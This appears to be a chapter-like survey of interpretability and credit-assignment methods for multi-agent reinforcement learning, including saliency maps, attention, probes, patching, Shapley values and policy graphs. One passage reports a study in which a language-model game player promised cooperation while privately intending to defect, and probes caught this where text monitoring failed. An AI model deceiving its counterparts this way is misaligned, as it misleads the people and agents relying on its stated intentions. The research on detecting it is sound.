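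They also tested the method on a case where they knew the answer. They trained agents to copy an expert player on screens where a few pixels at the top revealed the expert's move. For control agents, those pixels were random. The researchers could not tell the two kinds of agent apart by watching them play, but the saliency maps differed clearly in all three games. They then showed 31 students videos of one agent of each kind and asked which had the more robust strategy. Without the maps, 35.5 per cent picked the control agent. With the maps, 58.1 per cent did. Seeing the same clips a second time may have helped a little, but the students generally mentioned the highlighted pixels when explaining why they had switched.

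Saliency also helped to find a fault in training. In Ms. Pac-Man, several half-trained agents did not track the ghosts. Greydanus and colleagues therefore looked at the rewards and noticed that the agent received no penalty for being caught by a ghost.

### Would a random network give the same picture?

A heat map can look convincing just because it highlights what a person would look at. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests for this problem in image classifiers. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the map. In the other, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised them. A map that explains what a network has learned should change in both cases.

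Plain gradient maps changed when the weights were randomised. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values on the way back through the network and produces cleaner pictures, gave almost the same maps even when every weight was random. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. For two other methods, which multiply gradients by the input, randomising the weights scrambled the signs of the values, but the outline of a bird remained visible, so a person looking at the map might not notice that the weights were random.

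Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reply that the choice of images may explain that result. If the image is a single digit on a black background, even a random network's map may highlight the digit, because there is nothing else to highlight. They therefore joined pairs of photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from the first group. Guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the untrained one, so it passed the test. Yona and Greenfeld suspect that the test is too weak to separate good methods from bad ones, and they don't conclude that guided backpropagation is faithful.

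For a driving policy, a fair version of the test needs several cars in view, because almost any map will highlight B if B is the only car nearby. If a map of a busy road highlights the nearest car both with A's trained weights and with random ones, it shows which car is nearest but nothing about A's policy.

### Stories drawn from saliency

Even a saliency map that depends on the network needs interpreting. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims about game-playing agents from 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Forty of the claims were about what the agent had learned, not just where it was "looking". Only three came with further experimental evidence. Some were almost untestable, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

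Atrey and colleagues turned three such stories into predictions and tested them by changing the game. They used Toybox, a version of the Atari games in which researchers can set the position of every object.

The first story comes from Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall. Good players open a tunnel and send the ball through it. The tunnel is often salient, which suggests that the agent aims at tunnels. If so, the tunnel should stay salient when the wall and tunnel move sideways together. Instead, it became less salient when they moved left and more salient when they moved right. This contradicts the general claim that the agent aims at tunnels wherever they are, though it may still have learned to aim at tunnels in one part of the wall, since a network need not treat both sides alike.

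In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure. The researchers froze the score, counted it down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. The agent's results worsened by different amounts, but saliency on the score hardly changed. Correlations between the change in results and the change in saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274, and all but one were statistically insignificant. The saliency maps correctly showed that the score mattered to the agent, but not which changes to the score would worsen its results.

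The third story was that Amidar agents watch enemies more closely as the enemies approach. In 1,000 recorded frames, one of the five enemies showed a weak but statistically significant correlation in the expected direction (−0.275). When the researchers varied that enemy's distance from the agent, the correlation was −0.028.

These results come from single agents in two games, and the researchers picked behaviors that looked interesting, so we can't tell from them how often such explanations are wrong. They show that a plausible explanation needs to be tested by experiment. On the ramp, a bright patch on B's speed would fit either an agent that has learned "B is yielding" or one that has learned "traffic is slowing".

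### Lines between cars

Some networks compute weights for their inputs as part of choosing an action, and a researcher can simply read these off. Leurent and Mercat (2019), in *Social Attention for Autonomous Decision-Making in Dense Traffic*, built an early driving policy of this kind. It works in four steps:

1. The network turns the description of each car, including its own, into a separate list of numbers.
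2. From its own car's list it computes a query $q$. From every car's list it computes a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$.
3. It compares the query with each key and converts the results into weights that add up to 1:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_i/\sqrt{m})}{\sum_j \exp(q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{m})}$$

where $m$ is the length of a key, 32 in this network.

4. It adds up the values in proportion to their weights, and further layers turn the result into scores for slowing down, holding speed and speeding up.

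If the scaled comparisons for three cars are 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The attention map has a line from the learning car to each of the others, and the line's thickness is proportional to the weight. The network computes two sets of weights in parallel, in two "heads" with separate parameters.

Leurent and Mercat trained one car to cross an intersection among simulated vehicles that followed fixed rules, so this is not MARL. Over 120 training runs, their attention network earned more reward than two other networks. A plain network crashed often, and one that received the scene as a grid waited until the intersection was empty. One of the attention network's two attention heads gave most of its weight to cars coming from the left, and the other to cars ahead and to the right. In one scene, the car had stopped, and most of its attention was on an approaching vehicle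 that might cross its path. When that vehicle began to turn right, the attention on it dropped and the car accelerated.

The car may well have waited because of that vehicle, but the drop in the weight is not enough to show it. The vehicle's new heading changed both its weight and its value list, so the drop in the weight may not be why the car stopped waiting. As with ELV's concepts, a large weight on a value that favours no action has no effect on the choice.

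Another of their experiments shows that the lines don't indicate whether a policy has learned to rely on other cars yielding. They trained one policy on a road where it had to give way and another on a road where it had priority, then put both in the same starting position. The first yielded, while the second relied on the other cars to yield and drove more aggressively. A thick line to an oncoming car would be consistent with either behavior.

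### Can an attention weight be a reason?

The main debate over whether attention weights explain a network's output concerned networks that classify text. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, proposed that if the weights explain an output, they should agree with other measures of importance, and very different weights should produce a different output. They found that neither held reliably. In one film review, the network put most weight on the word "waste" and judged the review negative. When the researchers moved the weight to "was", the prediction stayed practically the same, even though the two words cannot both be the main reason for it.

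*Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) describes a related study by Serrano and Smith, in which setting the largest weight to zero often left the prediction unchanged. However, inputs with the largest weights generally mattered more than those with the smallest.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, object that Jain and Wallace altered the attention weights by hand, separately for each text, whereas a real network computes them with parameters learned with the rest of the model. They add that attention can offer an explanation without being the only possible one. In their own test, they trained whole networks to give similar predictions with different attention weights, then used each set of weights to guide a simpler model that saw one word at a time. For diagnosing diabetes from hospital notes, the original weights gave an F1 score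 of 0.753, the alternative weights 0.503 and equal weights 0.404 (F1 measures accuracy, with a maximum of 1). For a task about anaemia, however, the original and alternative weights did equally well. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, argue that the formal case against attention is mistaken, and they isolate a component of the weights that has a causal effect on the output.

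Attention weights may be a better guide to importance in the driving network than in most of the text networks. Jain and Wallace's main results concern recurrent networks, which mix information from neighbouring words before computing any weights, so the weight on a word is partly a weight on its neighbours. The average correlation between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across tasks in these networks, and from 0.48 to 0.84 in simpler networks that process each word separately. Leurent and Mercat's network also processes each car separately before the attention step, so each weight belongs to an identifiable car, but it would take a test on traffic to show that the weights also track importance.

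An attention weight can reasonably count as part of the reason for an action if changing the car it points to changes the action. To test this, an engineer could replay the intersection with the approaching vehicle turning right from the start, or with no vehicle there. If the learning car then goes without waiting, the replay is evidence that the approaching vehicle was part of the reason it waited. The attention weight was a useful hint about which vehicle to change.

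### Inside the layers

Other methods work on the activations themselves.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Recorded activations, with the true value of some property at each moment | A prediction of that property from the activations |
| Sparse autoencoder | A large collection of activations, without labels | A set of features, only a few of which are active at once |
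| Activation patching | Two runs of the network on inputs that differ in a known way | The change in the output when part of one run's activations replaces the same part of the other's |
| Circuit analysis | The effects of many patches to parts and connections | A small part of the network that accounts for a behavior |

A linear probe estimates a property from a network's activations, using a formula such as $\hat{y} = w \cdot h + b$, where $h$ is the list of activations and $\hat{y}$ is the estimate. Researchers fit $w$ and $b$ without changing the network. If the estimate is accurate on new data, the activations contain the property in a simple form.

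In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) studied agents in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. Each agent trained with many partners that differed in how fast they prepared ingredients and served soup. The agent could tell its partner which job to do, but it was not told the partner's speed. The researchers recorded the agent's memory in games with 46 partners and used probes to estimate each partner's speed from it. The probes did no better than chance at the start of a game but became more accurate as it went on. They worked much less well on agents that could not direct their partners. So a network trained only to earn reward can learn to store information about another agent, especially when it can use it. The partners in these games had fixed policies, so only one agent was learning.

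The same kind of probe might reveal A's estimate of how likely B is to yield, which no saliency map shows. But it could find this estimate only if A had trained with different kinds of drivers and had learned to tell them apart. If A had trained with only one B, which yielded 95 per cent of the time, that figure would be built into A's weights and would be the same in every recording, leaving the probe no variation to detect.

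Probes can also find information that an agent may not use. For example, a probe could estimate partners' speeds to some extent even from the memories of Overcooked agents trained with a single partner, perhaps because a record of recent events contains clues to speed whether or not the agent uses them. To see how much a network adds, *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares probes on a puzzle-solving agent's activations with probes that receive only what the agent observes. Probes can recover only modest information about hidden facts concerning opponents. *SkyNet* (2026) tests probes on card-playing agents, where the best network's activations accounted for about 17 per cent of the variation in the total value of the opponent's hidden cards. That network had extra training to represent such facts, and probes found no trace of them in the network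 without it.

Researchers now also probe language models that play games against one another. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) uses probes to recover what a model has inferred about its opponents' cards or roles. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026), one player sometimes promised to cooperate while intending to defect. A word-based classifier could not detect this intention from the player's private written reasoning, but the player's activations reflected it. This is a reason not to rely only on what a system writes about itself.

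### Features, patches and circuits

A probe can find only properties that someone thought to label. A sparse autoencoder looks for features without labels. It is a small network that turns the activations $h$ into a longer list $f$, then tries to rebuild $h$ from it. Training minimises

$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_k |f_k|$$

where $\hat{h}$ is the rebuilt version. The second term pushes most entries of $f$ to zero, so that each moment activates only a few features. Someone then has to work out what each feature means, usually by looking at the moments when it is most active.

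*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to language models trained in multi-agent games. It also cites reasons for caution from earlier studies, in which simpler methods detected concepts equally well or better, and language models' explanations of features scored similarly whether the features came from trained or randomised models. The second finding recalls Adebayo and colleagues' test, because an explanation that fits a random network equally well cannot be about what the trained network learned. In robot control, *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) checks features against events in the robot's recorded behavior. A driving engineer could do the same with events such as "B begins to brake".

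Activation patching tests whether part of a network affects the action. Suppose A's score for accelerating is 10 when B brakes and 4 when B holds its speed. The engineer runs the second scene but copies in the activations of one group of units from the first. If the score rises from 4 to 9, those units carry five sixths of the effect of B's braking, and A now accelerates because waiting scores only 8. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) describes a version for a language model playing on a nine-square board. The method takes two boards that differ in one square, swaps only the features linked to that square, and compares the resulting move with the best move on the other board.

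*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a full sweep needs a separate run for every component, which takes a lot of compute for a large model. Compute would hardly be a problem for the small policy networks common in MARL research. MADDPG's actors had two layers of 64 units, so testing every unit takes 128 runs per pair of scenes. A harder problem is that a patch explains one decision by one agent. If the patched car A accelerates, car B reacts, and from the next step on both cars are in situations that did not occur in either original run.

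A circuit is a set of network components that have been traced passing the relevant information to one another. Poupart and colleagues suggest isolating the actor's circuit in a network shared by an actor and a critic, using sparse autoencoders to find agents with similar roles, and adjusting activations to make agents more cooperative. Their paper proposes these as research directions for MARL and reports no experiments on them. The Overcooked probes and Grupen's experiments on overwriting concepts remain the more direct evidence about agents with partners, though Grupen's experiments required a network built for the purpose.

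### Explain the network or replace it?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should not rely on post-hoc explanations where lives or liberty are at stake. An explanation that matched the original model completely could replace it, and any other explanation is wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong the other 10 per cent, and a user who can't tell which cases those are can't trust any of the explanations.

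A simple model can also mislead when its outputs agree with those of the system it is meant to explain. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS, a program that US courts use to predict reoffending. Their model depended on race, and they concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all. Race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so the journalists' model could predict the scores well by using race even if COMPAS does not.

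This argument is strongest against surrogates, and Rudin defines an explanation as a separate model that imitates the first. It doesn't apply in the same way to a gradient or a patch. "Changing the lorry's speed to zero leaves A accelerating" is an exact but incomplete statement about A's network in one scene. Errors enter when someone treats it as an account of what A has learned, as Atrey and colleagues found. Rudin objects to saliency maps for a different reason, which is that they show which parts of the input a network relies on but not how it uses them. In one example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" were almost identical for the same photograph.

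Rudin also denies that readable models must be less accurate. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent, and being able to read the results helped the team correct faults in the data. Rudin reports never having come across a high-stakes application that needed an opaque model. That experience comes mostly from health care, criminal justice, energy and finance, where the model makes one prediction at a time from a table of meaningful features. Merging a car into traffic, by contrast, takes a series of decisions, and each one changes what the other drivers do. Vouros points out that a deep reinforcement learning system may contain several models whose accuracy and readability affect one another, so success with a single predictor may not carry over to such systems.

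Poupart and colleagues argue against readable designs for MARL, saying that such designs are hard to scale to many agents or complex tasks, often perform worse because they are rigid, and miss emergent behavior, meaning patterns that arise only when agents interact. Methods that work directly on a trained network don't require changing its design and can track it throughout training.

Their claim about performance is too general. HYDRAVIPER's trees outperformed the networks they came from on seven traffic lights, although nobody knows whether that would hold for hundreds of cars. Their point about emergence is correct, but it also applies to their own methods. A decision tree for car A doesn't show that cars A and B have learned to merge together, and neither does a saliency map of A's network. Showing that requires studying both cars at once.

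They also acknowledge weaknesses in post-hoc methods, including the known problems of saliency maps, "interpretability illusions" and measures with little predictive power. They call for better evaluation, including in situations unlike those in training. In doing so, they concede much of Rudin's case. Being able to run a method on any network is not evidence that its output is true.

Which argument matters more depends on whether developers can still choose the model. Before a car goes on sale, they can try a readable policy, and Rudin proposes that companies should at least have to report how well such models perform. For cars, comparing the readable policy with the network would need to include whole groups of vehicles using the readable policy, and human drivers it had never trained with. If the readable policy did as well as the network, developers would have little reason to sell the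 network.

After a crash, an investigator has to examine the network that was steering, because a readable policy trained afterwards would be a different policy. The investigator would do best to treat a saliency map or a probe as a source of guesses, then test each guess by replaying the scene with one thing changed.

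## Which agent made the difference to the team's result?

Replaying a scene with one car's behaviour changed can also show how much that car contributed to the result. A shared reward doesn't show this, because every member of the team receives the same number.

Suppose three cars meet at a merge. Car A comes up the ramp, car B can open a gap, and car C, driving behind B, can drop back so that B has room to slow down. When all three follow their trained policies, the team scores 9. A and B together score 6. Every other pair and each car alone score 0.

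An equal split would give each car 3 points, even though C is useless unless both A and B are there. Another simple method credits each car with the points the team would lose without it. That gives 9 to A, 9 to B and 3 to C, which adds up to 21, but the team scored only 9.

### Six orders of joining

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced into game theory in 1953, avoids this double counting. It adds the cars to the team one at a time and credits each car with the resulting increase in points. That increase depends on which cars joined earlier, so the method averages it over every possible order.

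| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| B, C, A | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 4 | 4 | 1 |

For a team $N$ of $n$ agents, agent $i$'s share is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

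where $S$ is a group of agents without $i$ and $v(S)$ is the score that this group achieves. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ join before $i$. Car A joins after B alone in one order out of six and adds 6. It joins after both B and C in two orders out of six and adds 9. Its share is $6/6 + 9 \times 2/6 = 4$.

Shapley values add up to the full team's score, provided that an empty team scores nothing. Agents that add the same amount to every group receive equal shares, and an agent that never adds anything receives zero. A and B receive equal shares because neither adds anything without the other. They would do so even if the merge required a difficult manoeuvre from A and only light braking from B.

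### Estimating shares by simulation

Unlike the credit weights that MIXRTs learns during training, Shapley values can describe any finished set of policies. Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2021), in *Collective eXplainable AI*, estimate them in four steps:

1. Pick an agent and a random group of its teammates.
2. Run an episode in which the agent and the group follow their trained policies.
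3. Run another episode with the same group but without the agent.
4. Subtract the second reward from the first, repeat this $M$ times and average the differences.

The program has to draw each group as often as Shapley's formula requires. If it picked every possible group equally often, it would compute a related measure, the Banzhaf index, which gives 3.75, 3.75 and 0.75 in the merge example. Heuillet and colleagues say only that they chose their groups at random. Still, in a game where three equally fast predators chase a prey, their estimates differed from the exact values by only 5 per cent on average. When they gave the predators different speeds, the predators that caught the prey more often got larger shares.

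They also tested six agents in Harvest, a game in which agents gather apples but must leave some on each tree so that more can grow. Five agents had similar shares. The sixth wandered around the map, sometimes bumping into the border, and had a share close to zero. When the researchers removed it, the team's reward stayed at about 450, as expected from that agent's share. An engineer could use this result to train a smaller team.

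### What does an absent car do?

Removing a car from a road scene is harder to interpret. If the engineer deletes B, its place in the lane becomes a gap that A can use, so B's opening a gap for A appears to contribute nothing. The usual solution is to keep the agent in the scene but replace its behaviour. Heuillet and colleagues compare three replacements: doing nothing, acting at random, and copying the actions of a randomly chosen teammate.

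The choice can change every share. In the merge example, C affects the score only when A and B are both present, so the result depends on what C does in their company when it counts as absent:

| Absent C's behaviour | A with B scores | A's share | B's share | C's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds its speed | 6 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Acts at random | 3 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Leaves the road | 9 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 |

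C's trained policy is the same in all three rows. C's share doubles in the second row only because a random driver behind B does more damage than a steady one.

The total can also change with the stand-in. *When Cooperation Must Change* (2026) proves that, for a fixed stand-in, the shares add up to the full team's score minus the score of a team of only stand-ins. If three random drivers would score −6 at the merge, the shares would add up to 15.

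In Harvest, the shares that Heuillet and colleagues obtained with idle stand-ins differed from those with random ones by 73.1 reward units on average, and the random stand-ins generally gave lower shares. They attribute this to random agents doing damage, for example by stripping trees, so they recommend idle stand-ins. But a stand-in team that does damage should increase the total of the shares. Random agents may also pick some apples by chance, which idle ones never do, and this would lower the shares.

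For a car, even "doing nothing" could mean either holding its speed or rolling to a halt in the lane. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026), which divides credit among moments in time, suggests choosing the stand-in to fit the question. A random stand-in measures contribution relative to random behaviour, while a fixed reference policy measures improvement over that policy. Using the agent's own policy tests whether a particular action mattered compared with what the agent usually does. For the merge, a model of a careful human driver would be a sensible reference, because B's share would then show what its training adds to ordinary careful driving.

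Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents that Matter*, found a similar dependence in teams of language models. In teams with a coordinator, measuring importance by removing agents concentrated it on a few of them, especially the coordinator. Replacing the model behind each agent while keeping its role spread importance more evenly. The ranking also depended on the outcome measured. In a medical team, replacing the model behind the "specialist" slightly reduced diagnostic accuracy but improved the ethics score the most. B's braking could likewise receive a large share of the credit for the team's safety and a negative share for its average speed.

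### A cheaper measure

A team of $n$ agents has $2^n$ possible groups, so three cars have 8 and twenty have over a million. Evaluating each group also takes many episodes, because chance affects the rewards. Sampling reduces the computation, but Heuillet and colleagues still needed about ten hours to estimate the shares of five Harvest agents with $M = 1{,}000$.

Mahjoub, de Kock and colleagues (2023), in *Efficiently Quantifying Individual Agent Importance in Cooperative MARL*, propose a measure that considers only the full team. At every step, their program copies the simulation once for each agent. In each copy it replaces that agent's action with no action and records how much the team's immediate reward changes. The average over $T$ steps is the agent's importance:

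$$I_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(r^t - r^t_{-i}\big)$$

Here $r^t$ is the team's reward at step $t$ and $r^t_{-i}$ is the reward when agent $i$ does nothing at that step. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of agents. By comparison, the exact Shapley calculation took about two hours for a single step with 20 agents.

In a foraging game and a simulated warehouse, each with four agents, the measure correlated strongly with Shapley values and with individual rewards that the agents never saw. Shapley values ranked the agents slightly more consistently. In another foraging test, the measure correctly ranked three agents with fixed skill levels of 1, 2 and 3.

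The measure may work better in these games than it would in traffic, because it covers only one step ahead. Suppose B's braking loses the team 1 point immediately but lets A merge three seconds later, which earns 10 points. By the time A merges, the gap is already open, so making B do nothing at that step changes little. B's average over the episode is therefore slightly negative, about $-1/T$, and A gets the credit for the merge.

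Comparing only with the full team also undervalues agents that can replace each other. If either B or another car, D, could open the gap for a merge worth 6, removing just one of them would not change the result, so both would score zero. Their Shapley values would be 1 each, and A's would be 4. Lu and colleagues observed this undervaluation in a team where two language-model agents had the same role. In most of their other tests, leaving out one agent at a time ranked the agents much as Shapley values did, at between a half and a twelfth of the cost. Asking a language model to imagine the team without an agent was cheaper still but unreliable. On a planning task, its predictions disagreed with actual runs in 30 to 52 per cent of cases.

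A low score doesn't always mean an agent is dispensable. In one StarCraft battle that Mahjoub and colleagues studied, the best strategy requires some marines to die early. They can't earn anything for the team after that, so their importance scores are low even though the team needs the sacrifice.

### Learning whose actions can be scrambled

Averages over whole episodes don't show when an agent mattered. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning*, present EMAI, which scores every agent at every step. It treats an agent as important if replacing its action with a random one would greatly change the team's reward. Trying all the combinations of agents and moments would take too long, so EMAI learns which actions it can scramble safely:

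1. The researchers run the trained team 500 times to estimate its usual return, $J(\pi)$. The team's policies stay fixed from then on.
2. They give each agent a partner, called a masking agent, which receives the same observation. At each step it either leaves the agent's action alone ($m_i = 0$) or replaces it with a random action ($m_i = 1$).
3. The masking agents learn together through MARL, using a centralised critic. Training pushes them to keep $|J(\pi) - J(\pi_\theta)|$ small, where $J(\pi_\theta)$ is the return with masking. They also earn a bonus of $\beta \sum_i m_i$ at each step, so they try to mask as many agents as they can.
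4. After training, a low probability of masking an agent means that the agent is important at that moment.

EMAI doesn't need to look inside the agents' networks, but it does need a simulator in which it can interfere with their actions.

To test the scores, the researchers randomised the action of whichever agent ranked highest at each step. They compared the effect on the reward with the effect of randomising an agent picked by chance:

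$$\text{RRD} = \frac{|R_e - R_o|}{|R_r - R_o|}$$

$R_o$ is the original reward, $R_e$ is the reward after disturbing the top-ranked agent, and $R_r$ is the reward after disturbing a randomly chosen one. A result of 1 means the ranking is no better than chance.

The researchers compared EMAI with three other methods. The first, StateMask, finds the moments that matter most to a single agent, and they applied it to each agent in turn. The second uses the values that training assigned to the agents, and the third uses gradients of the agents' action probabilities.

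| Task | StateMask | Values | Gradients | EMAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, mixed units | 2.45 | 2.87 | 2.66 | 4.34 |
| StarCraft, 27 marines against 30 | 0.74 | 0.94 | 1.12 | 1.60 |
| StarCraft, 8 marines a side | 1.14 | 1.49 | 1.24 | 1.86 |
| Football, counter-attack | 1.20 | 1.19 | 1.09 | 1.34 |
| Football, three against one | 1.10 | 1.04 | 1.06 | 1.22 |
| Particle world, spreading out | 2.12 | 2.39 | 2.14 | 2.83 |
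| Particle world, with communication | 2.86 | 2.25 | 2.21 | 3.63 |

EMAI did best in all seven tasks, although in football it was only moderately better than chance. The test also favours EMAI, because it measures the effect of random actions, which EMAI learns to predict.

Two further tests depend less on that. In the first, the researchers added noise to the top-ranked agent's observations. With eight marines a side, this reduced the team's reward by 1.43 when EMAI ranked the agents and by 0.41 to 0.53 when the other methods did. In the second, they replaced the top-ranked agent's action with one from a similar moment in a successful episode. In the football counter-attack, this raised the reward by 1.44 under EMAI, while the change under the other methods ranged from -0.63 to +0.07. EMAI also did best in the other tasks, so its scores help to find agents worth protecting or correcting.

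On a road, however, randomizing a car's actions would measure how much harm the car could do as well as how much it helps. A car driving steadily beside the merge may contribute nothing, but EMAI might rank it first because random steering could send it into the others. EMAI could also misjudge agents that can replace each other. If either B or D can open the gap, the masking agents could learn to randomize D's actions and leave B's alone, which would make B look essential and D unimportant.

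The researchers also showed replays with the important agents marked to 36 people. Seventy-five per cent thought EMAI's choices matched human intuition better than the other methods' choices, and 58 per cent thought EMAI helped identify flaws in the team's strategy. The study did not check whether anyone found a flaw. In the football example, EMAI marked the players most viewers would probably have picked without it: the one with the ball, then the one who received the pass, then the one who scored.

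### Influence without a reward

*Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Štrupl and colleagues, 2025) scores agents from their policies alone, which is useful when an investigator doesn't know the reward function. The method processes the agents' actions one at a time and measures how each action changes the policies of the teammates still to move. It then averages over the possible orders of the agents, as the Shapley value does.

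One version measures how much more certain an agent's teammates become about what to do. Suppose A is equally likely to accelerate or wait, but once B slows down, A accelerates with probability 0.95. The uncertainty in A's choice falls from 1 bit to 0.29 bits, so B receives credit for the reduction of 0.71 bits. Selmonaj and colleagues find that such credit tends to go to behaviour that helps the team succeed. But B also gets credit when A becomes more certain of a bad decision, for example if B slows because its brakes are failing and A wrongly expects a gap.

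### From contribution to blame

Heuillet and colleagues say that their shares are averages and cannot explain a single episode or action. EMAI scores single moments, but a high score for B doesn't show whether B mattered because it braked, because it was close to A, or because A had learned to rely on it. Finding the causes of a particular driving decision takes a different kind of analysis.

*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) takes one action in a recorded episode and estimates how a different action would have changed the outcome. It then uses Shapley values to divide part of that effect among the agents who acted later. In a simulated sepsis case, a clinician followed an AI assistant's advice and the treatment failed. Overriding the advice at one step would have given an 82 per cent chance of success.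 The method attributes 45.6 per cent of this effect to how the clinician and the AI would have acted afterwards, and the rest to changes in the patient's condition.

Dividing an effect correctly among agents doesn't settle who is to blame. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) uses Shapley values to divide up a team's failure, defined as the gap between its actual return and the best it could have achieved. The calculation has agents switch to the best policy available to them, rather than leave the team, while the others keep their original policies. Under this method, an agent can receive more blame for behaving in a way that improves the team's result.

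The ramp example illustrates this with new numbers. Suppose A always waits. The team scores 2 if B slows down unnecessarily and 4 if B holds its speed. If A accelerated instead, the team would score 10, the best possible score, if B slowed down and −30 if B held its speed.

| B's behaviour | Team's score | Shortfall | A's blame | B's blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slows down | 2 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Holds its speed | 4 | 6 | 3 | 3 |

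B's blame is the average of how much it could raise the score by changing first and how much it could raise it after A has changed. If B slows down, changing first would raise the score from 2 to 4. Once A has changed, the score is already 10 and B can add nothing, so B's blame is $(2 + 0)/2 = 1$. If B holds its speed, it can't improve the score while A waits. A can't improve it by changing first either, so B's change after A's would add the remaining 6 points, and B's blame is $(0 + 6)/2 = 3$. B's blame is therefore three times as high when it holds its speed, even though that is the better choice while A waits.

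Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no method can avoid penalising improvement while also assigning the whole shortfall, treating equal contributors equally and never blaming an agent that made no difference. Their alternative leaves part of the shortfall unassigned and satisfies a weaker version of the rule against penalising improvement. None of these methods accounts for who had right of way or what a careful driver would have done, both of which a court would want to know.

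After a crash between A and a human driver, an investigator would also have to estimate the human's policy. In Triantafyllou and colleagues' simulations, calculating Shapley values from estimated policies typically assigned an agent too much blame, and the error grew with the uncertainty. Their more cautious version never assigned an agent too much blame, but it left more of the failure unexplained as uncertainty increased.

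## Can a team's behaviour be summarised and questioned in words?

Shapley values and importance scores are numbers, but many questions about a team need answers in words. An engineer might ask when car A accelerates, or why it didn't merge before car B slowed down. A program can answer such questions from recordings of what the agents did, without looking inside their networks.

### Turning recordings into a graph

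A policy graph is a map of the situations an agent has met and what it did in each. Building one takes three steps:

1. Researchers run the trained agent many times and record every situation, the action it took and the situation that followed.
2. They translate each situation into predicates, which are simple statements such as "the gap is long" or "B is slowing down". Each combination of true and false statements becomes a node $s$ in the graph.
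3. They count how often each action $a$ led from one node to another, and turn the counts into probabilities:

$$P(s', a \mid s) = \frac{n(s, a, s')}{n(s)}$$

Here $n(s)$ is the number of times the agent was at node $s$, and $n(s,a,s')$ is the number of times it then took action $a$ and ended up at $s'$.

Suppose the recordings contain 200 moments when the gap was short and B was slowing down. In 150 of them A waited and the gap became long, in 30 A waited and the gap stayed short, and in 20 A accelerated and merged. The three edges have probabilities of 0.75, 0.15 and 0.10. If someone asks what A does when the gap is short and B is slowing down, the answer is that A waits 90 per cent of the time.

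The answer depends heavily on the choice of predicates. Suppose the only predicate is "the gap is long", and A accelerated in 60 of the 100 moments when it was true. A would seem to be acting partly at random. Adding a second predicate, "B is slowing down", might show that A accelerated in 57 of the 60 moments when B was slowing and in 3 of the other 40.

People usually choose the predicates by hand. A program can also choose them by looking for thresholds at which the agent's actions change, but Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Intention-aware policy graphs* that a category with an arbitrary threshold may mean little to a reader. They also object that a plain policy graph accounts only for the next action and leaves out the agent's goals. In their extension, the user proposes a goal, such as delivering soup, and the program calculates how strongly the agent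 appears to intend it at each moment. They acknowledge that attributing intentions to an opaque agent can be dangerous, so they also measure how reliable the attributions are.

### Two cooks

*Explaining the Behaviour of Reinforcement Learning Agents in a Multi-Agent Cooperative Environment* (2024) applies policy graphs to pairs of agents in five kitchens of Overcooked, the cooking game in which Mon-Williams and colleagues probed agents' memories. Ten predicates, some with more than two possible values, describe what the agent and its partner are holding, the state of the pot, the next move towards each of six kinds of object, and the direction in which the partner is standing. Their values allow 37,324,800 combinations, far more than the recordings of play could cover.

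At one node, the agent holds a dish, its partner holds an onion and the soup is ready. The agent moved right 80 per cent of the time. Otherwise it reached for an onion, which did nothing because its hands were full. An engineer can find this wasted action by reading the node, without watching any games.

The graph can answer three kinds of question:

- **What will you do in situation X?** The program averages the action probabilities over all the nodes that fit X. If it has no record of X or of anything similar, it gives every action the same probability, which a reader could mistake for indecision.
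- **When do you do action *a*?** It lists every node where *a* is the most likely action.
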